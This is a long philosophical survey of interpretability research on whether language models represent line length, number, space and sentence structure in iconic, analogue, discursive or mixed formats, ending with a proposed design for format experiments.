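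Haiku does something similar with its six-dimensional curve. The token for each line break carries the width of the line it ends. Some attention heads rotate the curve of counts so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. These heads therefore attend strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. The first head the researchers describe gives similar outputs with 5 characters left and with 17, but several heads with different rotations together distinguish all the cases. Near the end of the model, the space left and the length of the next word vary along almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't.

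Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether Haiku uses the curve. When they deleted the curve's six dimensions from an early layer, predictions got much worse where the next token was a line break and barely changed elsewhere. When they replaced the average activations for 42 characters with those for other counts, they could change whether Haiku broke the line before "aluminum".

The researchers also used the mechanism to cause a mistake. In records of changes to code, counting can start from the string "@@" instead of a line break. They inserted "@@" into the passage about aluminum without changing the length of the line. Some heads that normally attend to the previous line break then attended to the "@@" as well, which disrupted the prediction of a new line. Of the 180 two-character strings tested, most had a moderate effect, and the few that disrupted the prediction seriously were mostly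 code symbols or other delimiters.

The same activations can also be described as ten separate features, each of which responds to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. Together, the features give the count almost as well as the curve does. Gurnee and colleagues treat the two descriptions as equivalent, though they find the curve simpler. On either description, the heads rely on the order and spacing of the counts. Roughly the same rotation takes 40 to 45 and 90 to 95, whereas arbitrary symbols would need a separate rule for each pair. This is an objection to calling the ten features ten symbols, as someone who favours the discursive view might.

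### A compressed number line

Line length is a narrow subject, so it would matter more if models represented numbers in general by position. People seem to do this in part. They find it about as hard to tell 100 from 120 as 10 from 12, an instance of Weber's law. A common explanation is that people place numbers on a mental line with a logarithmic scale, where 1 is as far from 10 as 10 is from 100.

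Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, looked for such a scale in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Cacioli gave the models 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 in short sentences and measured how far apart the resulting activations were. At Llama's best layers, differences between the numbers' logarithms explained 83% to 88% of the variance in these distances, while differences between the numbers themselves explained 14% to 32%. The logarithmic fit was better in every layer of the second half of both models.

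Larger numbers also have more digits, so the distances might reflect the length of the numeral. Cacioli therefore estimated how much of the variance each factor explained after controlling for the other. Log-magnitude explained 55% to 63%, and digit count explained 8% to 15%.

Fangwei Zhu and colleagues had earlier concluded that models encode numbers linearly, because linear probes could recover the values. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) show that such conclusions depend heavily on the method. They found consistent compression along the direction in which activations for different numbers vary most, but not along the direction that best predicts the numbers' values, which is closer to what a linear probe finds. On their index, 1 means logarithmic spacing and 10 means the original spacing is intact. Llama-2-7B scored 0.83 along the first direction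 and 2.62 along the second, and Mistral-7B scored 1.05 and about 15.

Cacioli thinks both camps are right. A linear probe tests whether some direction in the activations gives the value, while the distances between activations show how they are spaced overall. A linear probe can succeed on a smooth logarithmic scale because the scale is nearly straight over short stretches. Results from Haiku support this explanation, since a linear probe predicted character counts from its activations with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect, even though the representations of those counts lie on a twisted curve. A successful linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a model represents numbers on an evenly spaced line.

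The evidence for compression has weaknesses. As a control, AlQuabeh and colleagues replaced the numbers with random strings of letters, which have a length but no numerical size. In Llama-2-7B, the strings were much less well ordered than the numbers, with a rank correlation of 0.45 compared with 0.97 for the numbers. But in Pythia-2.8B the correlations were 0.89 for the strings and 0.94 for the numbers, and the compression indices were 0.53 and 0.54, so length alone might produce much of the pattern in that model. Cacioli points out that any smooth compression would give distances similar to a logarithm's, and that the distances don't determine the representation's format.

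The line is not smooth either. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) tested the numbers from 4 to 20 in six models and found a break between 9 and 10. That step was 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as the average of the others, while a control step at 15 was of ordinary length. The logarithms of two numbers explained some of the variance in the distances between them, and whether the pair straddled 10 explained a further 5% to 27%. The effect was about 4 to 13 times larger at 100. The models showed no such break between temperatures that people call cold and those they call hot.

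The number of tokens can't be the whole cause, because Llama stores 9 and 10 as one token each and still has the break. These activations seem to reflect both how large a number is and how people write it. This doesn't make them discursive, because a representation can have a gap in its scale and still keep the numbers in order. People also show jumps in reaction time at decade boundaries when they compare two-digit numbers.

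There is much less evidence that models use the number line than that Haiku uses its curve. Cacioli shifted Llama's activations along the direction for magnitude while the model compared quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". At layer 5, this changed the probability of its answer by 2.8 percentage points, about four times the effect of a shift in a random direction. At layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, the effect was only 1.2 times that of a random shift. This may mean that the model doesn't use the pattern where it is clearest. But a shift along one straight direction is a crude test, since it would push Haiku's activations off their curve, and Llama's later layers may represent magnitude in a form that such a shift doesn't change.

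Cacioli gives another, less convincing reason to think a model can have the geometry without using it. Mistral had the same logarithmic pattern as Llama but scored 50%, no better than guessing, when asked which of two numerals was larger. In the study of breaks at 10 and 100, however, the same version of Mistral scored at least 99.9% on a very similar question. The wording of the first prompt probably caused the low score.

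### Spatial layout

Space matters more than number for the iconic view because a layout has parts. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, gave a small Llama 3.2 model sentences such as "The cup is above the table." Linear probes identified the spatial relation almost perfectly. Within a three-dimensional subspace of the activations, "left" and "right" had nearly opposite directions. Adding the directions for "above" and "right" gave a direction about 7 degrees from the model's own direction for "diagonally above and to the right".

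In the full activation space, that gap was 67 degrees. The regularity in the slice is real, but most of the difference between the model's representations of these phrases lies outside the slice.

The researchers then added one of the six directions to the activations just before the model answered, and checked whether it named that direction. It did so every time for "above", "below" and "left", 79% of the time for "right", 62% for "in front" and 5% for "behind". A space in which things can move forwards but hardly ever backwards isn't working as a three-dimensional space. The successes also have a simpler explanation. The directions came from sentences that contained the relation words, so adding one may just have made the matching word more likely, without moving a cup in any internal layout.

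A harder test is to make the model infer a position that the text doesn't state. An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, set three kinds of problem for versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, which had to answer without written reasoning:

- working out where one object is relative to another from a chain of statements such as "A is left of B"
- keeping track of which way someone is facing after a series of turns
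- finding the final coordinates of a point after a series of moves, rotations and reflections.

Probe scores were much lower than in the cup-and-table study. In the instruction-tuned Qwen model, the best R² for relative position was 0.37. For facing direction it was about zero, and the model's answers were close to chance. For coordinates, the paper gives both 0.25 and 0.40. The near-perfect scores for cups and tables may therefore depend heavily on the relation word appearing in the sentence.

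An and colleagues do have evidence that Qwen uses what spatial information it has. When they replaced middle-layer activations on the coordinate problems with activations for a different position, the answers shifted towards the result for that position. The effect was strongest in layers 14 to 18. Deleting the most important spatial features reduced accuracy on these problems by 14.5%, while deleting other features made almost no difference.

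However, probe scores for spatial information peaked in the middle layers and fell sharply towards the end, where patching had little effect. This is only mild evidence against an internal layout, because the last layers have to produce a word and may no longer need the layout once they have the answer. The three kinds of problem also shared only 12% to 18% of their spatial features, which is stronger evidence against one. A single map of a town can serve someone who wants a route, a distance or a list of what lies north of the station, but these models seem to build something different for each kind of question. The features that mattered most also differed between English, Chinese and Arabic. Both models are small and date from 2024, so larger or newer ones may have more unified layouts.

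### When a matching structure represents something

All these studies find a structure in the activations that matches a structure elsewhere. Philosophers call a representation structural if the relations among its parts mirror the relations among the things it represents. Maley argues in *Structural Representation Is Analog Representation* that structural representations are the same as analogue ones.

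Maley's condition for a thermometer is that the heights of its column, *m*(*t*), keep the order of the temperatures, *t*:

if *a* < *b*, then *m*(*a*) < *m*(*b*),

provided that *a* and *b* differ by more than the smallest difference the thermometer can register. A greyscale photograph has the same feature in more dimensions. Darker and lighter points in the print stand for darker and lighter points in the scene, and the points also keep their order from left to right and from top to bottom. A simple map keeps the order of places without having a shade at each point. Analogue representations don't have to be continuous, since the second hand of a watch may move in ticks. Haiku's count could therefore be analogue even if the ten-feature description of it were the better one.

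The order also has to be natural. Suppose a device showed 0°C as 12 cm, 1°C as 44 cm and 2°C as 5 cm. We could invent an ordering in which 12 comes before 44 and 44 before 5, and the device would then preserve the order of the temperatures. Maley doesn't count this as analogue, because the invented ordering doesn't depend on how large the heights actually are. Similarly, sorting a language model's activations by count and connecting them will always produce a curve. The order along Haiku's curve is natural, because nearby counts have similar activations and the attention heads compare counts with widths by moving along the curve.

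Maley sets aside the question of what makes something a representation, but Williams (2025) addresses it in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* Matching structures are everywhere, so a match alone can't make one structure represent another. On the account Williams considers, the system must also exploit the match in a way that explains its success at some task. The standard example is the place cells in a rat's brain, each of which is most active when the rat is in a particular location. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, and according to several models of how rats plan routes, the brain uses these relations between cells to find the shortest way to a goal.

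Williams says that without evidence of use, a match between activations and a structure could still be a coincidence, or it could arise only because that structure resembles a second one, whose match with the activations explains the model's behaviour. For instance, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that the similarities among some models' activations for colour words modestly match the similarities among the colours. But if writers use the words for similar colours in similar ways, the activations may match the colours only because they match those patterns in writing.

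This worry is most serious for models that only receive and produce text, because it is hard to say what task they perform on colours or places. Williams still thinks there is a serious possibility that such models represent the world beyond text.

Haiku's character count passes this test easily. The model's task is to break lines, its success depends on how well the curve matches the lengths of lines, and the interventions show that the model uses this match. The worry about text doesn't arise, because the length of a line is a fact about text. For the same reason, the study can't show that models represent anything beyond text. That limits what we can conclude about the content of the representations but not about their format, since a photograph of a printed page is still a photograph.

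The other findings support this view less strongly. The shifts at layer 5 suggest that Llama exploits its number line a little. An and colleagues' patching suggests that Qwen exploits a representation of position, but the probe score is at most 0.40, so the representation matches position only loosely.

### From analogue to iconic

On Maley's account, thermometers and photographs are both analogue, so showing that a model has analogue representations doesn't show that any of them are like photographs. Quilty-Dunn's criteria for icons are stricter. An icon's parts must correspond to parts of what it represents, and each part must represent several properties at once. None of the findings clearly meets both criteria.

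Haiku's character count doesn't come close. Position on the curve gives one magnitude, and no part of the curve's current state stands for the first half of the line. It is a very good thermometer. (On Greenberg's broader use of "iconic", which includes dials and thermometers, it would qualify.)

There is some evidence about how models combine the different properties of a number. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, studied how several models represent the numbers from 1 to 9 in tasks such as counting, adding and saying what comes next. The numbers kept nearly the same arrangement relative to one another across tasks, but in Qwen2.5-Math the arrangement lay in largely separate dimensions for most tasks. When given sentences about odd and even numbers, that model represented size and parity along directions 88.8 degrees apart.

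A single vector for 7 thus carries both its size and the fact that it is odd. This resembles the second mark of an icon, but the angle between the two directions fits either format. A point in a colour photograph also has values on several independent scales, such as hue and brightness, but we would expect separate directions too if "odd" were a constituent that the model could attach to any number. The vector lacks the first mark, because it has no parts that stand for parts of seven.

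If the parts are token positions, the first mark is easy to find, because each position in the residual stream corresponds to a piece of the text. The vector at that position carries several properties of the piece, including which word it is and how far along the line it comes. By Quilty-Dunn's marks, the activations for a whole passage would then be something like an icon of the passage. But this follows almost entirely from how transformers work, so every transformer would count as iconic, whatever it had learned. The result also changes if the parts are directions instead. Gurnee and colleagues could delete the count without affecting most other predictions, which suggests that the model can use one property of a token without the rest. The test therefore has no definite result until someone specifies what the parts are, which is the same problem Balog raises about brains.

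The best candidates are the spatial representations. In the cup-and-table study, the activations for the objects clustered by position. If each object's vector encodes what the object is and where it is, and the model computes the relations among objects from those positions, then the model has something like Camp's maps, which place reusable markers in a meaningful layout. Such a representation would still contain less than a picture, which also shows what each thing looks like.

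Neither spatial study shows that a model reads relations from a layout in this way. Tehenan and colleagues changed one answer about one relation. An and colleagues changed the position of a single moving point, which a model could store as a short list of coordinates. Many of the models' mistakes on those problems were purely arithmetical, as we would expect if they were calculating with coordinates. To tell a map from a list of statements, researchers could describe a scene with five or six objects, shift the activations for one of them, such as a cup, and ask the model about its relation to each of the others. Moving the cup on a map changes all of those relations at once, whereas changing "the cup is left of the lamp" in a list leaves "the cup is left of the book" as it was.

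## The views that models mix formats or fit neither category

A language model could bind people to countries with separable tags and track the length of a line with a smooth curve, in which case it would have no single format. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that we should expect several vehicles and several formats in one network. English already has this variety, with names that refer to things, sentences that are true or false, and devices for marking a question or a command. Other philosophers argue that a model's states are too simple to be structured like a sentence or a picture. Still others argue that both categories come from objects that people read and look at, and are a poor guide to the inside of a machine.

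### Several formats in one network

Mallory's simplest case is tokenisation, which can identify each token by an arbitrary number. If "cat" is number 5,000 and "dog" is number 20,000, the difference between the numbers means nothing, as with numbers on football shirts. Mallory calls such representations nominal. Inside the network, directions in the space of activations carry other contents, and one direction may involve many units. Distances between activations can also carry content, because attention can measure them.

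To see how, take the two vectors that an attention head computes for each token, a query and a key. The head multiplies every query by every key to decide how much weight each token gives to the others. Suppose that one query is (3, 4) and two keys are (4, 3) and (5, 0). The products are 3×4 + 4×3 = 24 and 3×5 + 4×0 = 15, so the first key gets more weight. All three vectors have a length of 5, and when lengths are fixed, a larger product always means a smaller distance:

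|q − k|² = |q|² + |k|² − 2(q · k).

The squared distances here are 2 and 20, so the head has in effect found out which key is nearer.

This matters because Mallory sets a condition much like the one Williams considers, that a relation between two vehicles represents a relation between two things only if some operation exploits it. Suppose a house has one thermometer indoors and another outdoors. The difference between the heights of their columns always matches the difference in temperature. But if the heating responds only to the indoor column, nothing in the system uses the difference in height, so on Mallory's view it represents nothing. It could represent the difference in temperature if a device subtracted one height from the other.

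Mallory disagrees with Maley, who treats analogue and structural representation as one kind. Mallory accepts Maley's claim that two different vehicles may stand for the same thing without spoiling the match, but thinks a system can have analogue representations without representing any relations among the things they stand for. Such a system still benefits from the arrangement, because a small disturbance to a vehicle causes only a small error. Shea also separates analogue from structural representation. If similar rates of neural firing stand for similar numbers, a brain can use this organisation to add numbers, even if that falls short of structural representation.

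Mallory also distinguishes a medium, which is everything about a vehicle that can vary, from a format, which includes only the variation that the system's operations respond to. A language model's activations can vary in thousands of dimensions, so researchers will find many orderly patterns in them, some of which the model may never use. Llama's later layers, for example, may not use its compressed number line. Until someone finds an operation in those layers that does, the pattern there is evidence only about the medium. Most measurements of distance call for the same caution, because an attention head's learned weights may ignore most of the distance that a researcher measures.

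Interventions can show that a model uses a pattern. *Emergent Structured Representations Support In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* describes an experiment that isolated a small subspace of the residual stream shared across different prompts. Deleting it made the models' performance significantly worse, and restoring it in a corrupted run brought performance back. The models evidently use the subspace, though this alone doesn't show that they use the distances within it.

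Mallory thinks attention is what makes distances usable, and contrasts transformers with recurrent networks, an older design that reads a passage one token at a time and compresses it into one hidden vector. Recurrent networks have no operation that compares one token's vector with another's. But the contrast seems too sharp, because a recurrent network could use a relation between two magnitudes without attention. It could keep a line's width and the current character count as two numbers in its hidden vector, then learn weights that subtract one from the other. Attention does make such comparisons much easier, especially between distant parts of a passage.

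### Klein's argument from what stays the same

Klein (2025) argues in *What do Language Models Model?* that transformers have a much simpler format than human thought does. Klein has archived the paper as an unfinished draft but stands by its general argument.

The argument uses a notion of format from programming, which defines a format by what one can do to it and what stays the same afterwards. A list has an order, so a program can sort it, and adding an item always produces a new list. A set has no order, and adding an item it already contains changes nothing. Klein calls sets sublinear and lists linear. Formats with more structure than a list, such as trees, networks of links and two-dimensional grids, are supralinear. Both sides of the debate about iconic and discursive thought need a supralinear format, because phrases in a sentence nest inside other phrases, and each point in a picture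 has neighbours above and below it as well as to the sides. If a model's residual stream is at most linear, it contains neither inner sentences nor inner pictures.

Klein begins with transformers in which every token can attend to every other. Suppose that such a model has no information about the positions of words, and that it continues "cats eat fish and" with "rats". It must then continue "fish eat cats and" with "rats" too. The attention layer at "and" adds up contributions from the other words, perhaps 40% from "cats", 20% from "eat" and 30% from "fish", with the rest from "and" itself, and a sum is the same in any order. The model's other operations treat each vector separately. Klein calls this permutation invariance, and writes it as

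T(PX) = P T(X),

where X is the list of input vectors, T is the transformer and P is any reordering. Reordering the input just reorders the output in the same way.

Real models do distinguish the two sentences, because their designers supply information about position. The simplest method adds a position vector to each word's vector, so the input becomes something like (cats, 1), (eat, 2), (fish, 3), (and, 4). Shuffling these pairs doesn't lose the order of the sentence. But Klein thinks this makes order part of the content, and that the format is still a bag of numbered items.

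Models that generate text usually also have a mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Klein calls the result substring invariance. The vectors for the first four words of "When lions eat humans they get a bad" are the same at every layer as those for "When lions eat humans" alone. Since the mask separates earlier tokens from later ones, the format is at least linear.

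Klein argues that it is also at most linear. In "To fish, you need a rod", the word "fish" is a verb, while in "To fish, you are a giant" it is a noun. Only the later words show which it is, so the vector at "fish" is identical in the two sentences. Someone drawing a syntax tree connects the later words to "fish" and labels it accordingly. Klein thinks the mask prevents a transformer from doing this.

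Klein suggests that a model handles language so well by imitating an automaton, an abstract machine that reads symbols one at a time and changes state after each. An automaton that enters state A whenever it reads 0 and state B whenever it reads 1 needs a thousand steps to read a thousand symbols. A system that works in parallel can find the same states in one step by replacing every 0 with A and every 1 with B. Bingbin Liu and colleagues showed in 2022 that transformers can learn such shortcuts for many automata. On Klein's account, a language model computes the states of some automaton that could have produced its training text. It turns one sequence into another without needing to build trees.

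### Weak points in the argument

Klein rests too much on substring invariance. A listener also can't respond to the word "fish" in light of words they haven't yet heard. Klein points out that the states of any automaton have the same property, since what it does with the start of a string can't depend on what comes later. This includes automata that build a tree in memory as they read. The transformer is peculiar in that it can't go back and revise the vector at "fish", so it has to put the corrected analysis somewhere later, for example at "giant".

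Klein accepts that this could work in principle, but each later position would have to carry complete information about the structure so far, and Klein sees no obvious mechanism for that. Smolensky's tensor products are such a mechanism, because they pack several fillers and their roles into a single vector. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for this kind of packing in seven open models, including Llama-3.1-8b and GPT-OSS-20b.

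They took the vector at the full stop that ends a sentence and trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from it. With simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the reconstruction was always perfect. With more complex ones, it was typically right word for word more than half the time. They then built tensor-product vectors to approximate the models' own, with different kinds of role. Roles that recorded each word's position from both ends of the sentence worked best, and roles based on grammar did substantially worse.

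So a single later position can carry the arrangement of a whole sentence, which Klein doubted, though that arrangement is mainly word order, as Klein would predict. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, fitted tensor products with the roles of subject, verb and object to three language models' representations at full stops, and explained over 60% of the variance. That result can't be used to decide between a list and a tree, because every sentence followed one template and the subject was always the second word.

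McCoy and colleagues also replaced GPT-OSS's own vectors for its input with their constructed ones, in every layer, while the model did arithmetic, logic, coding and grammar tasks. Its behaviour stayed largely the same. They could also edit a word's role. After they moved "clever" from the subject to the object of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", a network behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The models therefore not only contain this structure but use it, although one can also move an item in a list.

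Evidence for trees comes from artificial languages. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained transformers on strings generated by grammars in which phrases nest inside phrases. *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026) describes the method they found as a kind of dynamic programming, in which small parts of a problem are solved first and the results reused for larger ones. According to *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026), linear probes could recover the grammars' abstract categories, the counterparts of "noun phrase", from the final layer. The same paper constructs transformers that represent trees of limited depth in small subspaces of their vectors, so the architecture doesn't rule trees out. These results don't show whether large models build trees from ordinary text, and the evidence about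 full stops gives some reason to doubt that they do.

Position is another problem for Klein's view, because a model that tracks positions could use them to build something more complex. Klein tested whether OpenAI's first GPT kept track of positions by comparing its residual stream with its original position vectors, and found that the match mostly disappeared after the first layer. But the test used only one sentence and a very early model, and it would miss positions that the model had recoded in another form. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, computes how far along a line it is and uses the result.

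A mask can also create information about order without position vectors. Klein's claim that a masked transformer without them is still indifferent to the order of the earlier tokens is true only of a single layer. In "cats eat fish and", the vector at "fish" draws on "cats" and "eat" in the first layer. In "fish eat cats and", "fish" comes first, so its vector draws on no other word. In the second layer, "and" therefore combines different vectors in the two cases, and the predictions can differ. Many current models, including the Llama models, also build position into attention by rotating each query and key through an angle that depends on its place in the text, so order in these models is more than a number attached to each item in an unordered collection.

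Klein's account of derived formats leaves the most room for inner sentences and pictures. Programmers often build a complex format out of a simpler one. For example, a list of 25 brightness values works as a picture five points wide for any program that treats item 12 as lying directly below item 7. The invariances restrict only the basic format, and training might produce weights that process a list this way. Klein acknowledges that it is an open question whether this happens.

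A model can carry information about a tree or a grid without using a tree or grid format. Sprevak and Fallon's *Intro to the Symposium* summarises a newer paper by Klein as holding that models can represent complex structures in formats that are remarkably simple compared with ours. A structured format also constrains what happens when the representation changes. In a proper graph format, for instance, adding a link between two points automatically adds the points if they are missing. A photograph of a graph carries the same information but doesn't provide that guarantee. To refute Klein, researchers would have to find a model whose operations maintain such guarantees from layer to layer.

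### Whether written reasoning changes the conclusion

Klein's argument concerns a single pass through the network, while written reasoning takes many. Substring invariance still holds, so the vector at "fish" doesn't change. But no single vector has to contain the whole analysis, because the model can write "here 'fish' is a noun" and use that sentence from then on. It can also draw a tree with brackets or copy a list in a new order.

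This weakens Klein's comparison with simple automata. Klein thinks finite automata suit transformers partly because neither has a memory for intermediate results, but written reasoning provides one. The comparison fits the first GPT better than current models that write at length before answering. But the format of the residual stream may not have changed. The written text is a sequence, and its brackets are further symbols in that sequence. A model could therefore rely on discursive structure in its text while its activations had only a linear format, much as someone can do long multiplication on paper without being able to hold the columns in their head.

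### Formats as sets of transformations

Klein defines bare formats by operations and invariants, but groups them into a few broad families. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani (2023), in *The Formats of Cognitive Representation*, define a format by the transformations a vehicle can undergo in a given system, and expect there to be many formats. What counts as the vehicle also depends on the system. In a paper map, it includes the printed shapes and colours but not the type of paper. In a brain, it includes something like firing rates but not the colour of the neurons.

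They use Camp's work on baboons to show how a format can help explain both what animals can do and what they can't. Female baboons belong to ranked families and also have a rank within their own family. They seem surprised by recordings in which a low-ranking female challenges a higher-ranking one. Camp suggested that baboons represent these ranks in something like a family tree, where moving one individual changes all its relations to the others at once, as on a map. A language-like format would be less efficient, and if baboons used one, it would be puzzling that they show so little of the same flexibility in other tasks.

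However, Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani are wary of the comparison with a diagram. In *Frames of Discovery and the Formats of Cognitive Representation*, they argue that inner representations share little with public ones beyond the minimum that makes both representations. For example, a computer's memory is easier to overwrite cleanly than ink. A map reader has to know the convention that a cross stands for a church, but a brain contains no readers, only further mechanisms that respond to some properties of the vehicle and not to others.

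A summary of that chapter, *Frames of Discovery and the Format of Cognitive Representation*, gives an example of how the analogy can mislead. People can follow a moving object while its colour and shape change. Some theorists explain this ability with an inner pointer modelled on the word "this". Andrew Rubner and Vernazzani propose instead that the visual system needs nothing like a word and re-identifies an object if at least one of the properties it is using for tracking persists. For example, it would treat a ball that turns from red to green as the same ball if the ball continues along its path. On this proposal, tracking should fail if all those properties change at once.

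The criticism of the analogy with sentences applies even to language models, which learn from public sentences and produce them, because it concerns the processing in between. There, later layers multiply vectors by weights, and no one interprets the vectors by a convention. The same analogy makes it hard to decide which parts of an activation Fodor's picture principle applies to. On the computational account, the parts of an activation are whatever the network's operations treat separately.

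On this account, "iconic" and "discursive" are useful only as names for groups of transformations, and even then they are rough. For example, researchers can swap the tags that bind people to countries as they would swap words, but they can also blend the tags, which isn't possible with words. Calling the tags discursive or analogue adds nothing to this description, and either label could suggest transformations that the tags don't allow.

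Kozak (2021), in *The Analog-Digital Distinction Fails to Explain the Perception-Thought Distinction*, also explains format by differences in processing, but keeps the iconic and discursive categories and separates them from the contrast between analogue and digital. On this account, discursive representations are systematic and can express logical relations, which pictures can't. Suppose some artists are beekeepers and all beekeepers are chemists. Someone might picture an artist who is also a beekeeper and a chemist, but that picture fits both the valid conclusion that some artists are chemists and the invalid one that all artists are.

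The binding studies have not tested everything that Kozak's criterion requires of a model. If a model had a state that separated "some" from "all", and changing that state switched the model between the two conclusions, "discursive" would describe something a picture can't do. This is a reason to keep the old categories for some purposes, even if they don't cover everything in a network.

### Whether pluralism could turn out to be wrong

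A view that allows any number of formats could fit any result, since a researcher can always name a new format for a state that behaves oddly. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani's view runs a greater risk of this because it allows different classifications for different scientific purposes. Their view and Mallory's become testable when tied to particular operations.

Mallory's condition yields a prediction about line breaks. A line with 42 characters and a limit of 50 has room for eight more, as does a line with 54 characters and a limit of 62. If a model uses the relation between the count and the limit, then changing its activations from those representing 42 and 50 to those representing 54 and 62 should leave its decision about the next word unchanged. Changing only one of the two should often alter the decision, as the line-length study found for the count. A model that had memorised separate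 responses to particular counts and widths could fail this test.

Pluralism also has a rival in Zhang and McCoy's proposal that tensor products underlie neural representations generally. They derive several standard interpretability methods from that one assumption. If a single scheme explained everything researchers find in activations, there would be less reason to speak of many formats. But a tensor product specifies only how fillers combine with roles, and a filler can have its own structure. Suppose a model reads that a red box weighs 40 kilograms and a blue box 60. If swapping the two roles in the representation swaps the weights in the model's answers, the representation has separable constituents. If moving one filler halfway towards the other also makes the model answer 50, the filler itself is analogue. One vector would then combine both formats, as Mallory's view allows. If the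 halfway point produced nonsense, the case for a mixture would be weaker.

Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani say they would give up on formats altogether if the relevant properties of vehicles changed with context in no systematic way, because any grouping would then be arbitrary. The evidence from language models is mixed. Binding tags largely carried over between tasks, which suggests a shared format, but different kinds of spatial problem shared few spatial features. If edits that work in one task keep failing in others, and nobody can predict where they will fail, a list of separate mechanisms would describe the model better than any account of its formats.

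## How a format experiment works and what each view predicts

In a format experiment, the experimenter gives a model the same content in several formats and compares how well it reasons from each. This doesn't require access to the model's activations, whereas most of the evidence so far comes from measuring or changing them. If a problem is easier in one format, that may be because the format better suits the model's own representations.

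### Five objects in four formats

Suppose a set of shelves has two rows of six places, and five of the places hold an object. Four sentences describe the layout:

- The lamp is one place to the right of the cup.
- The book is four places to the right of the lamp.
- The radio is one place above the book.
- The vase is five places to the left of the radio.

"Left" and "right" refer here to places on the same shelf, and "above" means directly above. The objects stretch across all six columns and both shelves, so they fit in only one way, and the sentences settle where each one is. The same layout in coordinates, counting places from the left and shelves from the bottom, is

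cup (1, 1), lamp (2, 1), book (6, 1), radio (6, 2), vase (1, 2).

As a text grid, with each object's initial and a dot for an empty place, it is

```
V . . . . R
C L . . . B
```

The fourth version is an image, a plain drawing of the shelves with the same initials in the same places.

A reader might then be asked what is directly below the vase. In the grid, the answer is the letter under the V. With the sentences, the reader has to use all four, starting at the cup and going one place right, four right, one up and five left. The horizontal moves cancel out (1 + 4 − 5 = 0), so the cup is directly below the vase.

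Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, call two representations informationally equivalent if a reader could construct each from the information in the other. They are also computationally equivalent if the same inferences are quick and easy from both. The four versions of the shelves are informationally equivalent but, for most people, not computationally equivalent.

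Larkin and Simon measured such a difference with a problem about three pulleys, two weights and some ropes. They compared a solver that reads through a list of statements with one that looks up information by its location. Both use the same laws of physics and find in seven steps that one weight is five times as heavy as the other. But the solver with the list has to search for the statements each step needs, which takes 138 checks in total. To confirm that only one rope holds up a weight, for example, it has to check every item. The other solver looks only at what is at or next to its current location, so it hardly has to search.

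How much a diagram helps depends on the solver as well as the diagram. Larkin and Simon suggest that physics students often see no point in drawing diagrams because they haven't learned how to make inferences from them. How easily someone solves a problem is therefore evidence about the solver, and Simon (1978) had already proposed using it that way in *On the Forms of Mental Representation*. In Simon's example, a rectangle twice as long as it is high has a diagonal and a line that cuts the rectangle into two squares, and the problem is to decide whether the two lines cross inside it. One person could prove from axioms that they do. Another could put the corners at (0, 0), (2, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 1), and calculate that the lines *y* = *x*/2 and *x* = 1 meet at (1, ½). Someone with a drawing could just look. Simon thought that most people who hear the problem in words promptly form a mental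 picture that works about as well as the drawing. Waszek (2022), in *Informational equivalence but computational differences?*, traces this way of comparing representations to the 1970s debate over whether mental images are really like images.

One format may also be easier simply because of practice. Larkin and Simon mention people who can read Russian in Cyrillic letters and English in Roman letters but have great difficulty reading Russian in Roman letters. This difficulty doesn't show that they think in Cyrillic. A language model was probably trained on far more prose than text grids, so if it does better with sentences overall, that is very weak evidence that its representations are discursive.

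### Making the contents match

The comparison is fair only if the versions carry the same information, and a grid can easily carry more. Suppose the last sentence is changed to "The vase is somewhere to the left of the radio." The vase could now be in any of five places, but anyone who draws a single grid has to put the V in one of them, unless the grid comes with a special convention. Coordinates can leave the position open, because (*x*, 2) with *x* less than 6 covers all five places. The experimenter could show five grids and explain that one of them is correct, which preserves the content but gives the model much more to read.

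With a layout this small, a program can check exactly whether two versions match. There are 12 × 11 × 10 × 9 × 8 = 95,040 ways to put five objects in twelve places. The program goes through them all and keeps those that fit each version. Two versions match if the same arrangements fit both. One arrangement fits the original sentences and five fit the changed version, so they don't match.

A realistic photograph would add details such as the colour of the vase and the title of the book, so the example uses a plain drawing. A model may also misread a drawing, so the experimenter should first ask it to name what is in each place. The experimenter should also vary the typography of the text grids, because an advantage that appeared in only one style would probably have more to do with the characters than with the format. The 2026 dataset in *Learning to Draw ASCII Improves Spatial Reasoning in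 Language Models* makes this check easy, since it presents layouts as images and as three styles of text grid, from bare spacing to panels with drawn borders.

For richer problems, nobody can list every possible situation, so people have to judge whether two versions match. In *Same Task, Different Statement*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote problems in mathematics, logic and coding. Each rewrite had to keep the original quantities, constraints and correct answers, and could not include intermediate results that a solver would have to work out. Software checked for missing numbers and changed units, GPT-4o compared the two versions, and people checked a sample. Two annotators judged 240 of the rewrites that had passed and agreed with each other on 95% of them.

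The ban on intermediate results is hard to apply to a grid because the grid shows directly that the vase is above the cup, which a reader of the sentences has to work out. But Larkin and Simon think diagrams are useful largely because they make such facts explicit, so removing this difference would remove much of what the experiment is about.

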